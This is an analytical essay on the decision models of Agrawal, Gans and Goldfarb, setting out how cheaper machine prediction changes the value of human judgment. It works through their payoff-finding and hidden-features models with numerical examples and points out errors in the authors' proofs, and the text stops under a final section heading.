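# Prediction versus Judgment: The Decision Models of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb

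## A decision split into prediction and judgment

Between 2016 and 2019, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, all at the University of Toronto, developed an account of how machine learning affects the value of human work. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer extracts a pattern from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The three economists treat its output as prediction and its economic effect as a fall in the price of prediction. In their account, a decision also needs what they call judgment, roughly the work of determining what the possible results are worth. They wanted to know whether judgment becomes more or less valuable as prediction gets cheaper.

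Their first answer came in a short essay for managers, *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2016), published on the Harvard Business Review's website on 17 November 2016. Two papers with small mathematical models followed. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2019), a decision-maker has to spend time finding out what an action would bring. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2018), the decision-maker may or may not notice something about the situation that nobody described beforehand. All three authors hold posts at the Creative Destruction Lab, a University of Toronto programme that supports start-ups, including AI firms. Agrawal founded it, Gans is its chief economist and Goldfarb is its chief data scientist.

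### From cheap arithmetic to cheap prediction

The essay opens with the "New Economy" of 1995, when many people expected digital communication to overturn the rules of business. According to the authors, economists looked for what had become cheap. They identified search and communication, and expected people to use more of both and more of whatever goes with them, which is roughly what happened. The authors apply the same method to machine learning.

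Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's main precedent is the semiconductor, which made arithmetic cheap. This immediately lowered the cost of work that already consisted of arithmetic, such as accounting and data analysis. The larger change came when engineers began to use arithmetic on problems that people had not thought of as arithmetical. Digital cameras, for example, replaced film and chemicals with computation, and music and communications also came to rely on it.

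*What to Expect From Artificial Intelligence*, a companion article in MIT Sloan Management Review, defines prediction as using information you have to generate information you did not have. This includes forecasting tomorrow's weather, but also naming the person in a photograph. People recognise faces easily but can hardly explain how, so nobody could write down the rules for a program to follow. Instead, a program trained on labelled pictures predicts the name.

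Cheap prediction should have the same two effects as cheap arithmetic. Tasks that already rely on prediction, such as stock control and demand forecasting, get cheaper, and people turn other problems into prediction problems, as they did with driving. Autonomous vehicles used to run only in warehouses and factories, where programmers could foresee what a vehicle would meet and write a rule for each case, such as slowing down if an object approaches. A city street would have needed an almost endless list of such rules, so developers set out to predict what a human driver would do. They fitted cars with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and recorded millions of miles of people driving. The AI learned from these records to predict how a driver steers, brakes or accelerates in response to what the sensors detect.

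The argument that cheaper prediction makes judgment more valuable relies on the distinction between complements and substitutes. Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the value of improving the other, and substitutes if it lowers that value. When arithmetic became cheap, the components of digital cameras gained value because people used them together with arithmetic, while film chemicals lost value because arithmetic replaced them. In the first paper, Agrawal and colleagues add the example of the spreadsheet. Before it, bookkeepers spent much of their time recalculating results whenever a figure or an assumption changed. The software took over that task and made accountants and analysts far more productive.

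In the essay's argument, then, a person's skill at predicting corresponds to the film chemicals. To identify what corresponds to the camera parts, the essay divides every human activity into data, prediction, judgment, action and outcome, and illustrates the division with a visit to the doctor. A patient comes in with a pain. X-rays, blood tests and monitoring supply the data. The prediction is the diagnosis, including the likely results of treatments A and B. For the judgment, the doctor weighs the options against the patient's age, lifestyle and family status, and they discuss how the patient feels about the risks and side effects. The action is giving treatment A, and the outcome is a full recovery with minor side effects.

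Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reason that when diagnosis becomes cheap, people will be diagnosed more often, and doctors will catch more conditions early enough to treat. There will then be more decisions to make about treatment. People provide the judgment in these decisions, so the authors conclude that demand for judgment rises as the cost of prediction falls.

This argument is about the number of decisions, and the essay gives no figures to support it. One reader, commenting on the copy on Gans's blog, drew the opposite conclusion from the same example, arguing that if doctors find illnesses earlier, there should be fewer of the emergencies and hopeless cases in which hard ethical choices arise. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger presumably varies by illness. The authors concede that the line between judgment and prediction "isn't clear cut" and that some judgment tasks will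 turn into series of predictions.

### Where payoffs come from

To get beyond examples, the authors went back to the textbook treatment of choice under uncertainty. A decision-maker chooses an action x from a set X. What the action brings depends on the state θ, a fact about the world that matters to the decision and is uncertain at the time, and the function u(x, θ) gives the payoff for every combination of action and state. Before choosing, the decision-maker may receive a signal s, which turns the initial beliefs about the state into the updated beliefs F(θ | s). The problem is then to find

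max over x in X of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s),

that is, to work out for each action its average payoff across the states, weighted by how likely each state is given the signal, and to take the action with the highest average. A prediction, in the models, is such a signal. The sharper it is, the better the choice.

In the textbook model, the decision-maker already knows the function u. Agrawal and colleagues ask "how a decision maker comes to know the function", and they call the work of learning it judgment. Judgment takes time and effort, and the decision-maker has to do it separately for each pair of action and state. The only exception is an action whose payoff is the same in every state. They assume the decision-maker already knows that payoff.

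Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use the example of credit card fraud. A bank has to approve or refuse a payment that may be fraudulent. If the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent, the choice is trivial. If it is unsure, the bank also has to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to approve a thief.

Suppose that approving an honest payment earns the bank $2, approving a fraud costs it $100 and refusing a fraud costs nothing. If the machine predicts a 5 percent chance of fraud, approving loses an average of $3.10 (0.95 × $2 − 0.05 × $100 = −$3.10). Whether refusing is better depends on the cost of turning away an honest customer, who may not mind or may cancel the card. If that cost is $10, refusing loses an average of $9.50 (0.95 × $10), so the bank should approve. If it is $1, refusing loses only $0.95, so the bank should refuse. The right decision therefore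 depends on a cost that the machine's prediction does not help the bank determine.

The example explains what judgment is better than it supports the essay's claim about judgment's value. If the machine were never wrong, the bank would approve every honest payment and refuse every fraud, and it would no longer matter whether an offended customer costs $10 or $1. Better prediction would have made that piece of judgment worthless, so prediction acts here as a substitute for judgment. This happens because the bank knew from the start which action is right in each state and lacked only the sizes of the losses. In the authors' later model, the decision-maker does not know even which action is right, so a perfect prediction still leaves something to judge. Whether prediction and judgment are complements in that model depends on how quickly the decision-maker can work out payoffs.

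Andrea Prat of Columbia University praised this departure from the textbook in a comment printed alongside the paper, *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019). Prat noted that almost all economists, computer scientists and decision scientists assume a known payoff function, and called the assumption highly unrealistic. Prat found the card-fraud example convincing and added one from university admissions. A university can train an algorithm on past applicants and their later grades to predict the grades of new ones. But it does not know how admitting people with high grades serves it in the long run, since that depends on whether its graduates become successful and ethical people who add to its reputation and finances. Prat holds that AI cannot answer this. Part of the question may be only a longer-term forecast, since graduates' careers leave records too, but someone would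 still have to decide how much weight to give a distinguished graduate relative to a generous one, which is closer to what Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb mean by judgment.

### Three meanings of one word

The essay defines judgment broadly. It includes weighing options, and when the authors explain why demand for judgment will grow, they cite "the application of ethics" and emotional support. A reader of the blog reasonably asked whether empathy was part of judgment or belonged under action. In the papers, the authors resolve this by leaving empathy out.

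The first paper defines judgment as "a very specific skill", that of working out payoffs. In its medical example, a machine might tell a physician that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6 percent chance of being benign, a 33.3 percent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 percent chance of not being real. Judgment means working out what a biopsy would be worth in each of those three cases, and what doing nothing would be worth. In the essay's example of a doctor's visit, this definition covers the conversation in which the doctor learns how much the patient minds the side effects, but not the comfort the doctor gives. The model's results about the value of judgment are therefore no evidence for the essay's forecast about emotional support.

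The second paper defines judgment differently again. The decision-maker starts with a rough idea of the payoffs, and judgment is the ability to recognise hidden features of the situation that change them. Agrawal and colleagues write that judgment is needed when nobody can describe the objective in advance, that is, code it. They associate it with intuition and with drawing analogies in unfamiliar situations. They also admit to defining it "in the negative", as an intervention that cannot be described, because a machine might learn to predict anything that can be described. Awkwardly, this means that a task stops being judgment once a machine takes it over, whereas finding payoffs remains the same job whoever does it.

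Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016), a draft of *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* dated 30 December 2016, already had the model with hidden features and the definition by what cannot be described, only six weeks after the essay. The payoff-finding model and the bank came later, in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), a July 2017 draft that kept the title but replaced the contents. The dates therefore do not support reading the three meanings as a gradual sharpening from essay to first paper to second. In August the authors renamed the new work *Prediction, Judgment and Uncertainty* (2017). By mid-September, when they presented it in Toronto at a conference they had organised for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research network, they had replaced "Uncertainty" with "Complexity", as the programme of NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017)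 shows.

The NBER issued this paper as a working paper in January 2018. In May 2018 it issued the older model with hidden features, under the original title. Both were published in 2019, the first in the conference volume and the second in the journal *Information Economics and Policy*, as *Exploring the impact of artificial Intelligence* (2019). The authors kept using both definitions, and *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) added a variant in which a decision-maker learns payoffs by experiencing a state instead of by thinking about it.

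### Who does the judging

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume in all of these texts that people judge and machines do not. They more or less take this for granted in the essay, but state it explicitly in the first paper, where they write that finding payoffs "requires human understanding of the situation: it is not a prediction problem". Their reason is that, apart from rudimentary experiments in closed environments, no AI of the time had a way to work out what a human being wants.

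Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb state the assumption most directly in a footnote, "we assume that only humans can do judgment". They need it to the extent that readers take the results as a statement about what humans are comparatively good at. The algebra requires only a decision-maker who takes time to find payoffs, and the equations would be the same if that decision-maker were a machine. The conclusion for workers would no longer follow, however, because a rise in the value of judgment helps workers only if they supply it.

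The authors also treated the assumption as provisional. In the second paper they describe judgment as uniquely human "at the moment", and in the paper on pricing Agrawal and colleagues remark that machines may in time learn to predict people's payoffs by watching them decide. The essay's account of driving already comes close to that. A system that predicts what a human driver would do has copied the driver's reading of the road and the driver's sense of how much risk a faster trip is worth. Another reader of the blog pointed out in 2016 that judgment may well be a complement to predictions about the state of the world, but that a prediction of what a person would do is a substitute for judgment.

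## When working out payoffs takes time

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal and colleagues assume that judgment delays action. A decision-maker can act at once on a rough idea of the payoffs or put off the decision while they think. The setting comes from *Thinking ahead* by Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2009), who wanted to explain why people rarely work out a complete plan before they act.

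State 1 holds with probability μ and state 2 with probability 1 − μ. The safe action yields S in both states. The risky action yields either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less, and the decision-maker does not know which it will yield in either state. In each state it yields R with probability v, independently of its payoff in the other state. A prediction reveals the state, and judgment reveals the risky action's payoff in that state.

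Suppose R = 10, r = 0, S = 6, μ = 0.55 and v = 0.5. Someone who knows nothing more expects 5 from the risky action and takes the safe one. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the safe action is the default, and that it remains the better choice if the risky action is known to be good in one state and bad in the other. Here, a risky action that yields 10 only in state 1 has an expected payoff of 5.5, which is still less than 6.

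In each period, the decision-maker can think about one state. With probability λ this reveals what the risky action pays there, and otherwise the decision-maker can try again in the next period. A payoff that arrives one period later is worth only δ times as much. Success may come at once (probability λ), after one period's delay (probability (1 − λ)λ, discounted by δ), after two, and so on. Adding up this series gives the ease of judgment,

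λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ).

λ̂ is the share of a payoff's value that remains after the wait. With δ = 0.95 and an even chance of success in each period, λ̂ is about 0.95, so a decision worth 8 is worth about 7.6 if the decision-maker has to think about one state first. λ̂ depends on urgency as well as on the difficulty of the question. If δ were 0.5, as in an emergency, λ̂ would be only 0.67 for the same decision-maker.

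The decision-maker also forgets the payoffs after each decision and has to work them out again for the next one. This assumption keeps the algebra simple, but it leaves out much of what people call good judgment, which they build up over many similar cases.

### Thinking without a prediction

Without a prediction, the decision-maker should first work out the risky action's payoff in state 1, the more likely state. If that payoff is 0, working out the payoff in state 2 can't change the decision. Even a payoff of 10 there would give the risky action an average of only 4.5, so the safe action would still be better.

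If the risky action pays 10 in state 1, it is worth 7.75 on average (0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 5), and the decision-maker could take it immediately. The reason to think about state 2 as well is that the risky action may pay 0 there, in which case the safe action would be better after all. Someone who finishes this second round of thought gets 10 half the time and 6 the other half, or 8 on average, but gets it later. Going on is therefore worthwhile only if 8λ̂ is more than 7.75, that is, if λ̂ is above 0.969. In general, the condition is

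λ̂ > [μR + (1 − μ)(vR + (1 − v)r)] / [vR + (1 − v)S].

The decision-maker must also choose whether to start thinking at all. Judging state 1 and then acting brings 7.75 or 6 with equal probability, an average of 6.875 before discounting for the delay. This beats an immediate 6 if λ̂ is above 0.873. With δ = 0.95, the two thresholds correspond to a chance of success per period of about 0.26 for judging one state and 0.61 for going on to the other. For some other payoffs, judging just one state is never best, and the decision-maker switches directly from no thought to a plan that may cover both states.

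### What a prediction adds

If a machine reveals the state before the decision-maker starts to think, this does not help someone who cannot judge. The risky action has an expected payoff of 5 in either state, so the safe action is best in both. Unlike the bank in the card-fraud example, this decision-maker does not know which action suits which state.

That result depends on v being the same in both states. Suppose the risky action had an 80 percent chance of paying 10 in state 1 and a 20 percent chance in state 2. The safe action would still be the default, since the risky one would pay 5.3 on average. But a decision-maker who learned that state 1 held would now switch to the risky action and expect 8. The prediction would raise the average payoff from 6 to 7.1 without any judgment. So prediction on its own is worthless only to people who have no idea beforehand which state favours the risky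 action, and few professionals know that little about their own field.

A prediction has two uses for someone who can judge. They can take the risky action in a state where it is good, even if it is bad in the other, and they don't have to think about a state that will not arise. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2005) already point out the second benefit in the draft of *Thinking Ahead*. Their decision-maker learns the state only after choosing whether to invest, so someone who invests first and thinks later never has to consider the state that did not occur. Agrawal and colleagues instead let a machine provide this information in advance.

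With a prediction in hand, the decision-maker thinks about one state and then gets 10 or 6 with equal probability, which is worth 8λ̂. This beats the safe action if

λ̂ > S / [vR + (1 − v)S] = 6/8 = 0.75,

or a chance of success per period of about 0.13. Prediction therefore makes judgment worthwhile for harder questions. When λ̂ is between 0.75 and 0.873, people think about the decision if they have a prediction and settle for the default if they do not.

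### Complements up to a point

To work out whether prediction and judgment are complements, Agrawal and colleagues suppose that the machine delivers a prediction with probability e, and that any prediction it delivers is right (they study a trade-off between frequent and reliable predictions separately). The expected payoff is e times the payoff with a prediction plus 1 − e times the payoff without one, so raising e adds more when the gap between these two payoffs is larger. Prediction and judgment are complements if easier judgment widens the gap and substitutes if it narrows it. In the example, the best attainable payoffs are as follows.

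| Ease of judgment λ̂ | Payoff without a prediction | Payoff with a prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 6.00 | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 6.19 | 7.20 | 1.01 |
| 0.969 | 6.66 | 7.75 | 1.09 |
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

The gap grows until λ̂ reaches 0.969 and then shrinks. This is Proposition 2 of the paper, under which prediction and judgment are complements below the threshold at which the decision-maker would go on to the second state, and substitutes above it.

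The reason is how often a person uses an improvement in judgment. Raising λ̂ by 0.01 adds 0.08 to the payoff of someone with a prediction. It adds only 0.07 for someone who judges one state without a prediction, because that person still has to guess about the other state and so gains less from the answer. When λ̂ is above 0.969, the person without a prediction may have to think twice before acting and benefits from faster thought both times, so the same improvement adds about 0.11. A prediction reduces the benefit of thinking faster because it removes the need for the second round of thought.

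In the working paper's abstract, Agrawal and colleagues write that prediction and judgment are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". This condition sets a lower limit on λ̂. Below 0.75, nobody judges and a prediction has no value, so small improvements in one do nothing for the other. The abstract omits the upper limit, above which judgment is so easy that the two become substitutes. Prat also describes the result simply as complementarity. Using a different model in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) conclude more cautiously that the ability to choose the right action in a known state is not necessarily a complement to tools that help people think.

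How much the upper limit matters depends on the numbers. Here the gap falls by only 0.09 between λ̂ = 0.969 and λ̂ = 1. If μ were 0.6, the highest value the assumptions allow with these payoffs, there would be no range in which prediction and judgment are substitutes. If both states were equally likely, that range would begin at λ̂ = 0.94, which corresponds to a chance of success per period of about 0.43.

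The word "substitutes" in the proposition refers only to the value of *improving* judgment. Being able to judge at all is always worth at least as much with a prediction as without one, even in the range where the two are substitutes. At λ̂ = 1, judgment raises the payoff from 6 to 8 with a prediction and from 6 to 7 without one.

The amount of thinking people do bears more directly on the essay's forecast that demand for judgment will rise. For a hard decision, with λ̂ between 0.75 and 0.873, a prediction leads people to think when they would otherwise take the default. Between 0.873 and 0.969, they think about one state with or without a prediction. Above 0.969, people with a prediction think about one state, while people without one think about one and a half on average, because half the time they go on to the second state. So in the model, a prediction reduces judgment per easy decision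 by a third, and total judgment would rise only if people made enough additional decisions to outweigh that reduction.

### Many states

Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless regard prediction and judgment as more naturally complements, because of complexity. Someone without a prediction has to choose a single action to cover every state that might arise. The more states there are, the less likely one action is to suit nearly all of them, so knowing the payoffs helps less. In the example, free and instant judgment raises the payoff without a prediction from 6 to 7. With ten equally likely states and the same R, r, S and v, the payoff would rise only to 6.24, because the risky action would have to be good in at least seven of the ten states to beat the safe one. With a perfect prediction, the same judgment would give a payoff of 8, regardless of the number of states.

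They therefore extend the model to N states, in three groups:

- In states 1 to k, the machine recognises the state and somebody already knows the best action, so a programmer can build it into the machine.
- In states k + 1 to m, the machine recognises the state but a person has to work out the payoff.
- In states m + 1 to N, the machine can tell only that one of them holds. Thinking is not worthwhile, and the safe action serves as the default.

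Writing μᵢ for the probability of state i, the expected payoff is

V = Σ(i = 1 to k) μᵢ[vR + (1 − v)S] + λ̂ Σ(i = k + 1 to m) μᵢ[vR + (1 − v)S] + Σ(i = m + 1 to N) μᵢS.

With ten equally likely states, k = 2, m = 5 and λ̂ = 0.9, the automated states contribute 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, the judged states 0.9 × 0.3 × 8 = 2.16 and the default states 0.5 × 6 = 3, for a total of 6.76. The assumption that thinking is not worthwhile in the last five states holds here. Even complete knowledge of all five payoffs would raise the average there only from 6 to 6.44, and the loss from the delay in thinking about a single state would be larger than that gain.

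AI can now improve in two ways that both raise the payoff but have opposite effects on how much people judge. If the machine learns to recognise one more state, m rises from 5 to 6 and the payoff rises to 6.88. People then judge in four of the ten states instead of three, and any improvement in λ̂ is worth a third more. If instead somebody works out the best action in one of the three judged states and programs it, k rises from 2 to 3 and m stays at 5. The payoff rises to 6.84, but people judge in only two states, and any improvement in λ̂ is worth a third less.

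A rise in m may also lead in time to a rise in k. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that when people judge in newly recognised states, others can study those judgments and program them. They do not model how quickly this happens, although the long-run demand for human judgment depends on it.

Self-driving cars are an example of a large k. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb suggest that better prediction could put automated vehicles on open roads because it is fairly easy to describe what a car should do once its situation is known.

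Agrawal and colleagues also use the model to question a common view, which they attribute to the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo among others, that people have the advantage over machines in more complex tasks. Suppose the states are ordered by how often they occur. The most common ones are easy to program because people have met them many times and know what to do. In the rarest ones nobody can tell which state holds, so the best course is a fixed default, which a machine can apply as well as a person can. Human judgment is useful in the middle, in states that are rare enough to need thought but common enough for the machine to recognise. In a more complex task, rare states account for more of the cases. If the ten states in the example became twenty while k and m stayed at 2 and 5, the payoff would fall from 6.76 to 6.38, and people would judge in 15 percent of cases instead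 of 30.

This argument is sound within the model but depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the default yields S in every state, so it can never end in disaster. The second is that people are no better than the machine at telling the rare states apart. This excludes cases such as a driver realising that the figure ahead is a police officer directing traffic, which the car's software may have missed.

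Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb were more cautious about employment as a whole. Their *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists four direct effects of automated prediction: it replaces people who predict, encourages firms to automate the decision too, makes human decision-makers more productive and makes new kinds of decision possible. They conclude that theory cannot determine the net effect. They also note that self-driving cars still needed human supervision because of unusual situations in which failure would do serious harm.

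### Contracts and the boundaries of the firm

A contract is like a program in that it specifies what the parties will do in each state. When a machine can recognise more states, it is worthwhile for the parties to plan for more of them in advance, so Agrawal and colleagues expect contracts to have fewer gaps. Employment is different when a prediction requires human judgment, because nobody can specify the right action in advance or measure afterwards whether the employee took it. They speculate that employers will rely more on subjective performance assessments and long-term relationships.

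They then ask whether a buyer should have a supplier make the decisions or bring the work in-house. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier gets an agreed sum and has no reason to spend effort on judgment, so the default applies in the states from k + 1 to m. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays for the judgment and the supplier provides it. If the work is done in-house, the buyer does the judging, but at a higher cost. Bajari and Tadelis (2000) had shown in a model of procurement that cost-plus contracts suit complex projects better than fixed-price contracts do, and that in-house production suits them better than buying.

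The chapter is inconsistent about how m and k affect in-house work. Agrawal and colleagues first write that bringing work in-house becomes more attractive as m rises and less attractive as k rises. In the next paragraph, they conclude the opposite, that a rise in m will lead to less in-house work and a rise in k to more. They do not explain the reversal, but both answers can be right because they can refer to different alternatives.

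In the earlier example of ten states with k = 2 and m = 5, suppose that λ̂ is 0.95 for a supplier on a cost-plus contract and 0.85 in-house. The buyer settles for less judgment in-house because it costs more there. In the model, the cost of judgment does not depend on m or k, so only the following gains matter.

| Arrangement | Gain if m rises to 6 | Gain if k rises to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 0.00 | 0.20 |
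| Cost-plus | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| In-house | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Compared with a fixed price, in-house work gains 0.08 when m rises and loses 0.08 when k rises, which is the paper's first answer. An additional state that needs judgment favours the arrangement under which somebody judges. Compared with cost-plus, in-house work loses 0.08 when m rises and gains 0.08 when k rises, which is the paper's second answer. Both of these arrangements include judgment, so an additional state that needs it favours the one that provides more.

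The second answer needs a further condition. If the supplier on a cost-plus contract provided the amount of judgment that was best for the buyer, the buyer would never bring the work in-house, because the same judgment costs more there. The buyer can do better in-house only if the supplier provides too much or too little judgment, and the signs reverse only if the supplier provides too much. A supplier who gets every cost back might plausibly do so, but Agrawal and colleagues do not argue for this.

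They apply the second answer to airlines. Silke Forbes and Mara Lederman found that large airlines are more likely to own their regional partners where bad weather often disrupts schedules. Agrawal and colleagues predict that better forecasts will lead to more such ownership if the airlines can automate the response to a delay, and to less if a person still has to decide what to do. The model implies the reverse for an airline whose realistic alternative to ownership is a fixed-price contract with its regional partner.

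## Two kinds of judgment and the limits of attention

In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, the decision-maker starts out knowing more than in the payoff-finding model. The state is either good or bad, each with probability ½, and the risky action yields R in the good state and r in the bad one. With the earlier payoffs of R = 10, r = 0 and S = 6, the safe action is again the default.

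A prediction is now valuable without any judgment, because the decision-maker knows which action suits which state, as the bank did in the card-fraud example. If the machine reveals the state with probability e, the expected payoff is

e(½R + ½S) + (1 − e)S,

or 6 + 2e in the example. Agrawal and colleagues describe this as prediction allowing people to take riskier decisions. Someone who always has a prediction gets 10 half the time and 6 otherwise, while someone without one always gets 6. The payoff varies more with a prediction, but as long as predictions are right and nothing about the situation is hidden, it is never lower.

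### Noticing opportunities and noticing costs

Judgment is useful in this model because the decision-maker may not know everything that affects the risky action's payoff in the good state. With probability ρ/2 there is a hidden opportunity, which raises that payoff from R to R + Δ. With the same probability there is a hidden cost, which lowers it to R − Δ. The two never occur together, and their effects cancel out on average. Agrawal and colleagues treat noticing opportunities and noticing costs as separate skills. If there is an opportunity, the decision-maker notices it with probability λg (g for good news), and if there is a cost, with probability λb (b for bad news).

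They also assume that Δ is large enough to change which action is better. With Δ = 5, someone who has noticed an opportunity but does not know the state expects 7.5 from the risky action (half of 15), which is more than the 6 from the safe action. Someone who knows that the state is good but has noticed a cost expects only 5 from the risky action, so the safe action is better.

Whether noticing something helps depends on what the person would have done otherwise. Let ρ = 0.4, so that each hidden feature has a probability of 0.2.

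| Prediction | Choice without judgment | Discovery that changes it | Average gain if the person never misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Safe | Hidden opportunity | 0.2 × (7.5 − 6) = 0.30 |
| Good state | Risky | Hidden cost | 0.2 × (6 − 5) = 0.20 |
| Bad state | Safe | None | 0.00 |

Half of all predictions are of the good state, so the ability to notice costs is worth 0.10 per prediction. The expected payoff is therefore

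e(8 + 0.1λb) + (1 − e)(6 + 0.3λg).

A higher e gives more weight to λb and less to λg. Better prediction is therefore a complement to judgment about hidden costs and a substitute for judgment about hidden opportunities (Proposition 1 of the paper). Someone who never has a prediction gains nothing from noticing the risky action's hidden costs, because they avoid that action anyway. If they always have a prediction, they already take the risky action whenever the state is good, so noticing a hidden opportunity doesn't change their choice. In the example, the two kinds of judgment are equally valuable when e = 0.75.

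In general, raising e changes the value of λg by ½ρ[S − ½(R + Δ + r)], which is −0.3 here, and the value of λb by ¼ρ[S − (R − Δ)], which is 0.1 here. The working paper's proof has ½ρ instead of ¼ρ in the expression for λb because it omits the ½ probability of the good state. This error does not affect the sign, and the proof of Proposition 4 has the correct factor.

Agrawal and colleagues compare the result to the "bad news principle", which Ben Bernanke applied in 1983 to investments that cannot be undone. Delaying such an investment is worthwhile only if the investor might learn something that would make them abandon it.

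Agrawal and colleagues' own application, in the December 2016 draft, is radiology. When a scan shows a possible tumour, the safe action is an invasive examination, which is costly but conclusive. Their slides for a February 2018 workshop describe the risky action as waiting to see whether more symptoms develop. Better machine reading of scans lets doctors wait more often. It also makes it more valuable to recognise when a patient needs the examination even though the machine rates the mass as probably harmless. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said in 2016 that it was no longer worth training radiologists. Agrawal and colleagues thought it possible that one radiologist would do the work of many, but they were unwilling to call the training obsolete. They left open whether radiologists or other doctors would supply the remaining judgment.

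The result is less favourable to judgment as a whole. If a person is equally good at noticing opportunities and costs, prediction and judgment are complements only if

S − r > 2(R − S),

that is, if the risky action can lose more than twice as much as it can gain, relative to the safe one. The example fails this test, since 6 is less than 8. Someone who never misses a hidden feature gains 0.30 from that ability without predictions and only 0.10 with a prediction for every decision. If S were 7, the condition would hold, and the gain would rise from 0.10 to 0.20. So even in a model where only people can judge, cheaper prediction may lower the value of a good all-round judge, contrary to the essay's general claim.

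This is partly because the model allows only two actions. An investor who could put in twice as much money after noticing an opportunity would still benefit from noticing it, however good the predictions were.

### Frequent or reliable predictions

So far every prediction has been right. In the drafts of both papers, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also consider a machine that can deliver predictions more often only if a larger share of them are wrong. Its designer has to trade off frequency, e, against reliability, a, the probability that a delivered prediction is right. They mention that e could also stand for the probability that a person understands the prediction, in which case the designer gives up some reliability to make predictions easier to explain.

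Suppose a frequent machine makes a prediction for every decision and is right 80 percent of the time, while a reliable machine makes a prediction for half of the decisions and is always right.

Agrawal and colleagues prove in their August 2017 draft, and in an earlier version in the July draft, that easier judgment favours fewer and more reliable predictions in the payoff-finding model. They reason that a prediction saves a second round of thought. This saving matters less when thinking is easy, so having a prediction becomes less valuable relative to having an accurate one.

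This can be tested with the numbers from the previous section's example. After the frequent machine makes a prediction, a decision maker who finds that the risky action pays 10 in the predicted state expects 9 from it (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5). One who finds that it pays 0 there takes the safe action, which pays 6. The frequent machine is therefore worth 7.5λ̂, provided this is at least 6. The reliable machine gives the average of the payoffs with and without a perfect prediction.

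| Ease of judgment λ̂ | Frequent machine | Reliable machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6.00 | 6.20 |
| 0.873 | 6.55 | 6.49 |
| 0.969 | 7.27 | 7.21 |
| 1.00 | 7.50 | 7.50 |

Between 0.969 and 1, the frequent machine loses its lead, as the proposition implies. Between 0.873 and 0.969, people think about one state with or without a prediction, and easier judgment raises the value of frequency and of reliability in the same proportion. Below 0.873, easier judgment favours the frequent machine, which goes from 0.20 behind to 0.05 ahead. In this range people think only if they have a prediction, so easier judgment makes having one more valuable. The proof misses this range because its payoff formula is correct only if someone without a prediction always judges at least one state. The proposition therefore holds only for decisions that are fairly easy to judge.

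The first row also illustrates a remark in the draft about increasing returns to reliability. At λ̂ = 0.8, the frequent machine is worth no more than the default, and no one would act on its predictions unless it were right more than 80 percent of the time. Small improvements in reliability add to the payoff only above that level.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb cut the section with this proof before publication. In the 2019 chapter, subtitled *A Theory of Decision-Making and Artificial Intelligence*, they still promise to relax the assumption of perfect prediction "in a later section", which no longer exists. They also still conclude that better judgment makes accurate predictions more valuable relative to frequent ones. Someone who reads only the chapter cannot check this claim or see where it fails.

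In the model with hidden features, Agrawal and colleagues reach the opposite answer. Being better at noticing hidden costs favours predictions that are more frequent and less reliable (Proposition 2). For someone who never notices a hidden cost, both machines in the example yield 7.00. For someone who always does (λb = 1), the frequent machine yields 7.08 and the reliable one 7.05. The skill is useful when the machine correctly reports the good state, which the frequent machine does in 40 percent of decisions and the reliable one in 25 percent.

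If instead the person never misses an opportunity (λg = 1, λb = 0), the reliable machine yields 7.15. The frequent machine still yields 7.00, because people use this skill only when they have no prediction, and that machine always provides one.

The two papers differ because they consider skills used at different times. Noticing hidden costs helps only after a prediction, so that skill favours more frequent predictions. In the payoff-finding model, people use the same skill with and without a prediction, and in easy decisions they use it more without one. A designer would need to know how people would decide if the machine made no prediction, and neither paper offers evidence on that.

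Agrawal and colleagues prove Proposition 2 only for cases where Δ is at least R − r, and they write that there is no clear answer otherwise. The example is outside that range, since 5 is less than 10, but the result follows from their payoff formula anyway. Let A = R + ½ρλb(S + Δ − R) be the average payoff after a correct prediction of the good state, and let B be the payoff without a prediction. The value of a little more frequency, relative to a little more reliability, is then

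a/e − (2B − S − r) / [e(A − r)].

A higher λb raises A. Because 2B is always more than S + r, this raises the whole expression, which favours frequency. A higher λg raises B and favours reliability.

The formula also omits part of the explanation Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb give. They argue that judgment protects people from unreliable predictions, since someone who notices a hidden cost takes the safe action and avoids the consequences if the prediction was wrong. But the formula assigns the bad payoff r to every wrong prediction of the good state, even when the person has already switched to the safe action. With this corrected, the frequent machine yields 7.20 instead of 7.08 for someone who never misses a cost, and the reliable one still yields 7.05. The correction strengthens Proposition 2. It also supports their expectation that human judgment in radiology is worth more if the machine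 often wrongly clears patients, whereas the printed formula implies the reverse.

### When people leave the decision to the machine

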